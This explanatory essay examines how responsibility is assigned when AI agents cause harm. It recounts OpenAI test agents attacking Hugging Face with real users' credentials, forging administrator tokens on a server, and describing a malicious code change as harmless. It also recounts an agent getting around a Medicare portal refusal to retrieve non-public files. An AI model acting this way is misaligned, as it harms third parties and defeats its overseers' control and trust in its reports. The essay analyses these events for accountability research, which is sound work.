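Hugging Face would have gained much less. The agents used real users' credentials and worked through a server rented by someone else, so their requests appeared to come from other people. An agent evading controls has no reason to sign its requests. Signatures would also have been unreliable once the agents had access to the means of producing them. During the incident, the agents obtained a signing key for administrator tokens on an OpenAI server and forged tokens that the server accepted.

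It is also unclear whether better identification would have prevented the attack. On 27 June the staff already knew which test was behind the suspicious activity, but no rule required them to stop it.

### The Medicare portal and the Spanish notification

In the Hugging Face case the victim noticed the attack first. In Australia it was the operator, and the victim noticed nothing.

An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it got around a refusal on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

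| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | staff at the responsible agency find the email | 84 |

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

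Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email. He said the company delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first, but conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the Australian investigation is also examining why government systems failed to detect the access.

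Better agent identification might have shortened the first 54 days, if the portal had recorded an operator's name and somebody had checked it. It would not have affected the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email, when people chose to wait. A duty to report incidents within a fixed period would address that delay more directly. The government is considering such a duty, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome one.

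Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI had kept and searched records of its test runs. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents it found this way, and the search costs it over 500,000 US dollars a day. An operator that had not kept such records, or had chosen not to search them, would have had no incidents to report.

The Spanish case shows that investigators can learn little about responsibility from a model's name. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received its first notification of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent used a "known language model", changed personal data and gained access to invoices. Biometric Update interprets this as an agent going rogue, but the agency's wording is equally consistent with a criminal instructing the agent.

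An investigator who knows which model was used can go to its developer, who may be able to match the time and content of the requests to a customer's account. If the model's weights are free to download, the operator can run it on his own computer, leaving the developer with no requests to match. The agency would then have to trace network addresses and payments, as in any other break-in. The Spanish notification has reached the third step of the procedure at best, the Medicare case got past the fourth with the operator's help, and the Hugging Face investigation got as far as the human decisions.

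### Can software find the decisive error?

When agents produce thousands of pages of logs, nobody can read them all, so researchers are trying to automate the search for the source of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, and language models were then tested on identifying both.

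The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Part of this difference is because a log contains far more steps than agents. In the refund case, a random guess between the two agents would be right half the time. Models identified the agent more accurately when shown the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they went through the log step by step.

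Later work improved step accuracy. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model suggest why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy from 16.7% to 47.5% on logs from automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on logs from systems designed by people. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead planted errors in successful runs and trained a small model on the resulting failures, whose causes were therefore known. The model outperformed much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

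These figures come from 2025, and newer models may do better. But when METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts in the summer of 2026, they still found serious errors in the results. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analyses also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent being examined. One failed to make clear that the agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless.

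The investigators needed it because they had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. A reasonable use of such tools is to suggest which steps a person should read first. If the shop withheld payment from the contractor because a program attributed the failure to version 5.1, it would be relying on a method that misidentified the responsible agent nearly half the time in the original benchmark.

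The usefulness of identifying a decisive error also depends on how the term is defined. In these benchmarks, each task has a correct answer, and one early mistake often causes the whole task to fail. The Hugging Face intrusion had hundreds of participants, and removing any one of them would probably have changed little.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

An investigation may trace every step that led to the harm and still find nobody who seems to deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. In his view, it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, so society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes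 nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do.

Critics reply that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. A person who lets an untested dog loose in a playground can be responsible for a bite without knowing which child it would bite. This objection is persuasive in the Hugging Face case. No one at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, but by 5 July the staff knew that agents in the same test had taken over an internal server. The responsibility gap is wider where there was no warning, or where many people each contributed a small part that looked harmless.

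Elish (2019) described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which public attention focused on the pilots, although the design of the automation had helped to confuse them.

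Tomas is in this position. He had the last chance to stop the payment and his name is on the approval, but with four items in the message and 40 requests a day, he had little real control. Even a full record can work against him if the shop cites only the three seconds from it. He or his representative should therefore be able to see the whole record, including the workload his employer set.

### How people divide the blame

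Experiments suggest that the danger to people in Tomas's position is real. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which participants were asked about invented accidents where a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine had both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

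The case with two errors resembles the version of the refund in which the carrier's record showed "delivered", but the agent ignored it and Tomas did not look at it. If people judge refunds as they judge car accidents, a manager who decides by intuition will be too lenient with the software, and so will its supplier's customers.

However, people do hold AI partly responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared human and AI advisers on bail decisions. Participants blamed both to a similar degree for the same task, but assigned humans more of the continuing duties, such as acting properly in future. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), participants judged that a car's warning system shared responsibility with the driver when it used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded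 both systems as mere tools.

Participants had nothing at stake when they gave such answers, and most of these cases concern cars rather than payments. The answers are still a practical reason to establish the facts before asking anyone who is to blame.

### Who answers in law

Courts have so far had little difficulty with simple cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada argued before a Canadian small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, but under the same reasoning a shop would be responsible for what its AI assistant told a customer.

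Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so a good record remains useful to both sides.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a company's purely financial loss. The shop therefore has to rely on its contract with the contractor.

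Negligence is harder to apply than a contract. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and what a reasonable person would have done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a workshop with lawyers, former officials and engineers, notes that these standards could become difficult to apply when human intent is only one of many causes. Participants warned against looking only at developers and deployers, since platforms, integrators and users also shape an agent's behaviour.

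Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to establish here. Schneier asks why US prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. A reader of his blog answered that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. In some transcript passages, agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, but this does not show what any employee intended. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Australia's taskforce is examining whether the Medicare access broke Australian law and whether existing law suits such cases.

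### Disputes that a record cannot settle

In the refund case, the full record shows nearly everything that happened, but the shop and the contractor can agree on all of it and still disagree about who pays.

| Question | What the record settles | What the parties can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant exceed its authority? | no, it had a manager's approval | whether three seconds of attention count as approval |
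| Did version 5.1 have the delivery record? | yes or no, if someone saved the carrier's answer | whether the contractor promised correct ratings or only reasonable care |
| Did Tomas check the claim? | he did not open the file | whether the shop could expect him to, at 40 requests a day |
| Who set his workload? | the shop | whether this reduces what the contractor owes |

More logging would not help resolve the disagreements in the last column, which are about what each party owed the other. The participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop favoured assigning responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability, so that each part of an agent's lifecycle has one responsible party. Each party can then price its risk and set up its own safeguards.

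The shop and the contractor can do much of this in a page of their contract. The contractor could bear the loss whenever its agent rates a claim as low risk even though the carrier has confirmed delivery. The shop could bear the loss when the carrier's data was missing or late, and could promise not to recover any of it from a manager whose workload exceeded an agreed limit. These terms work only if both sides save the carrier's answer with every rating. They should also agree how quickly each must tell the other about a suspected error, since the contractor might notice one weeks before the shop does.
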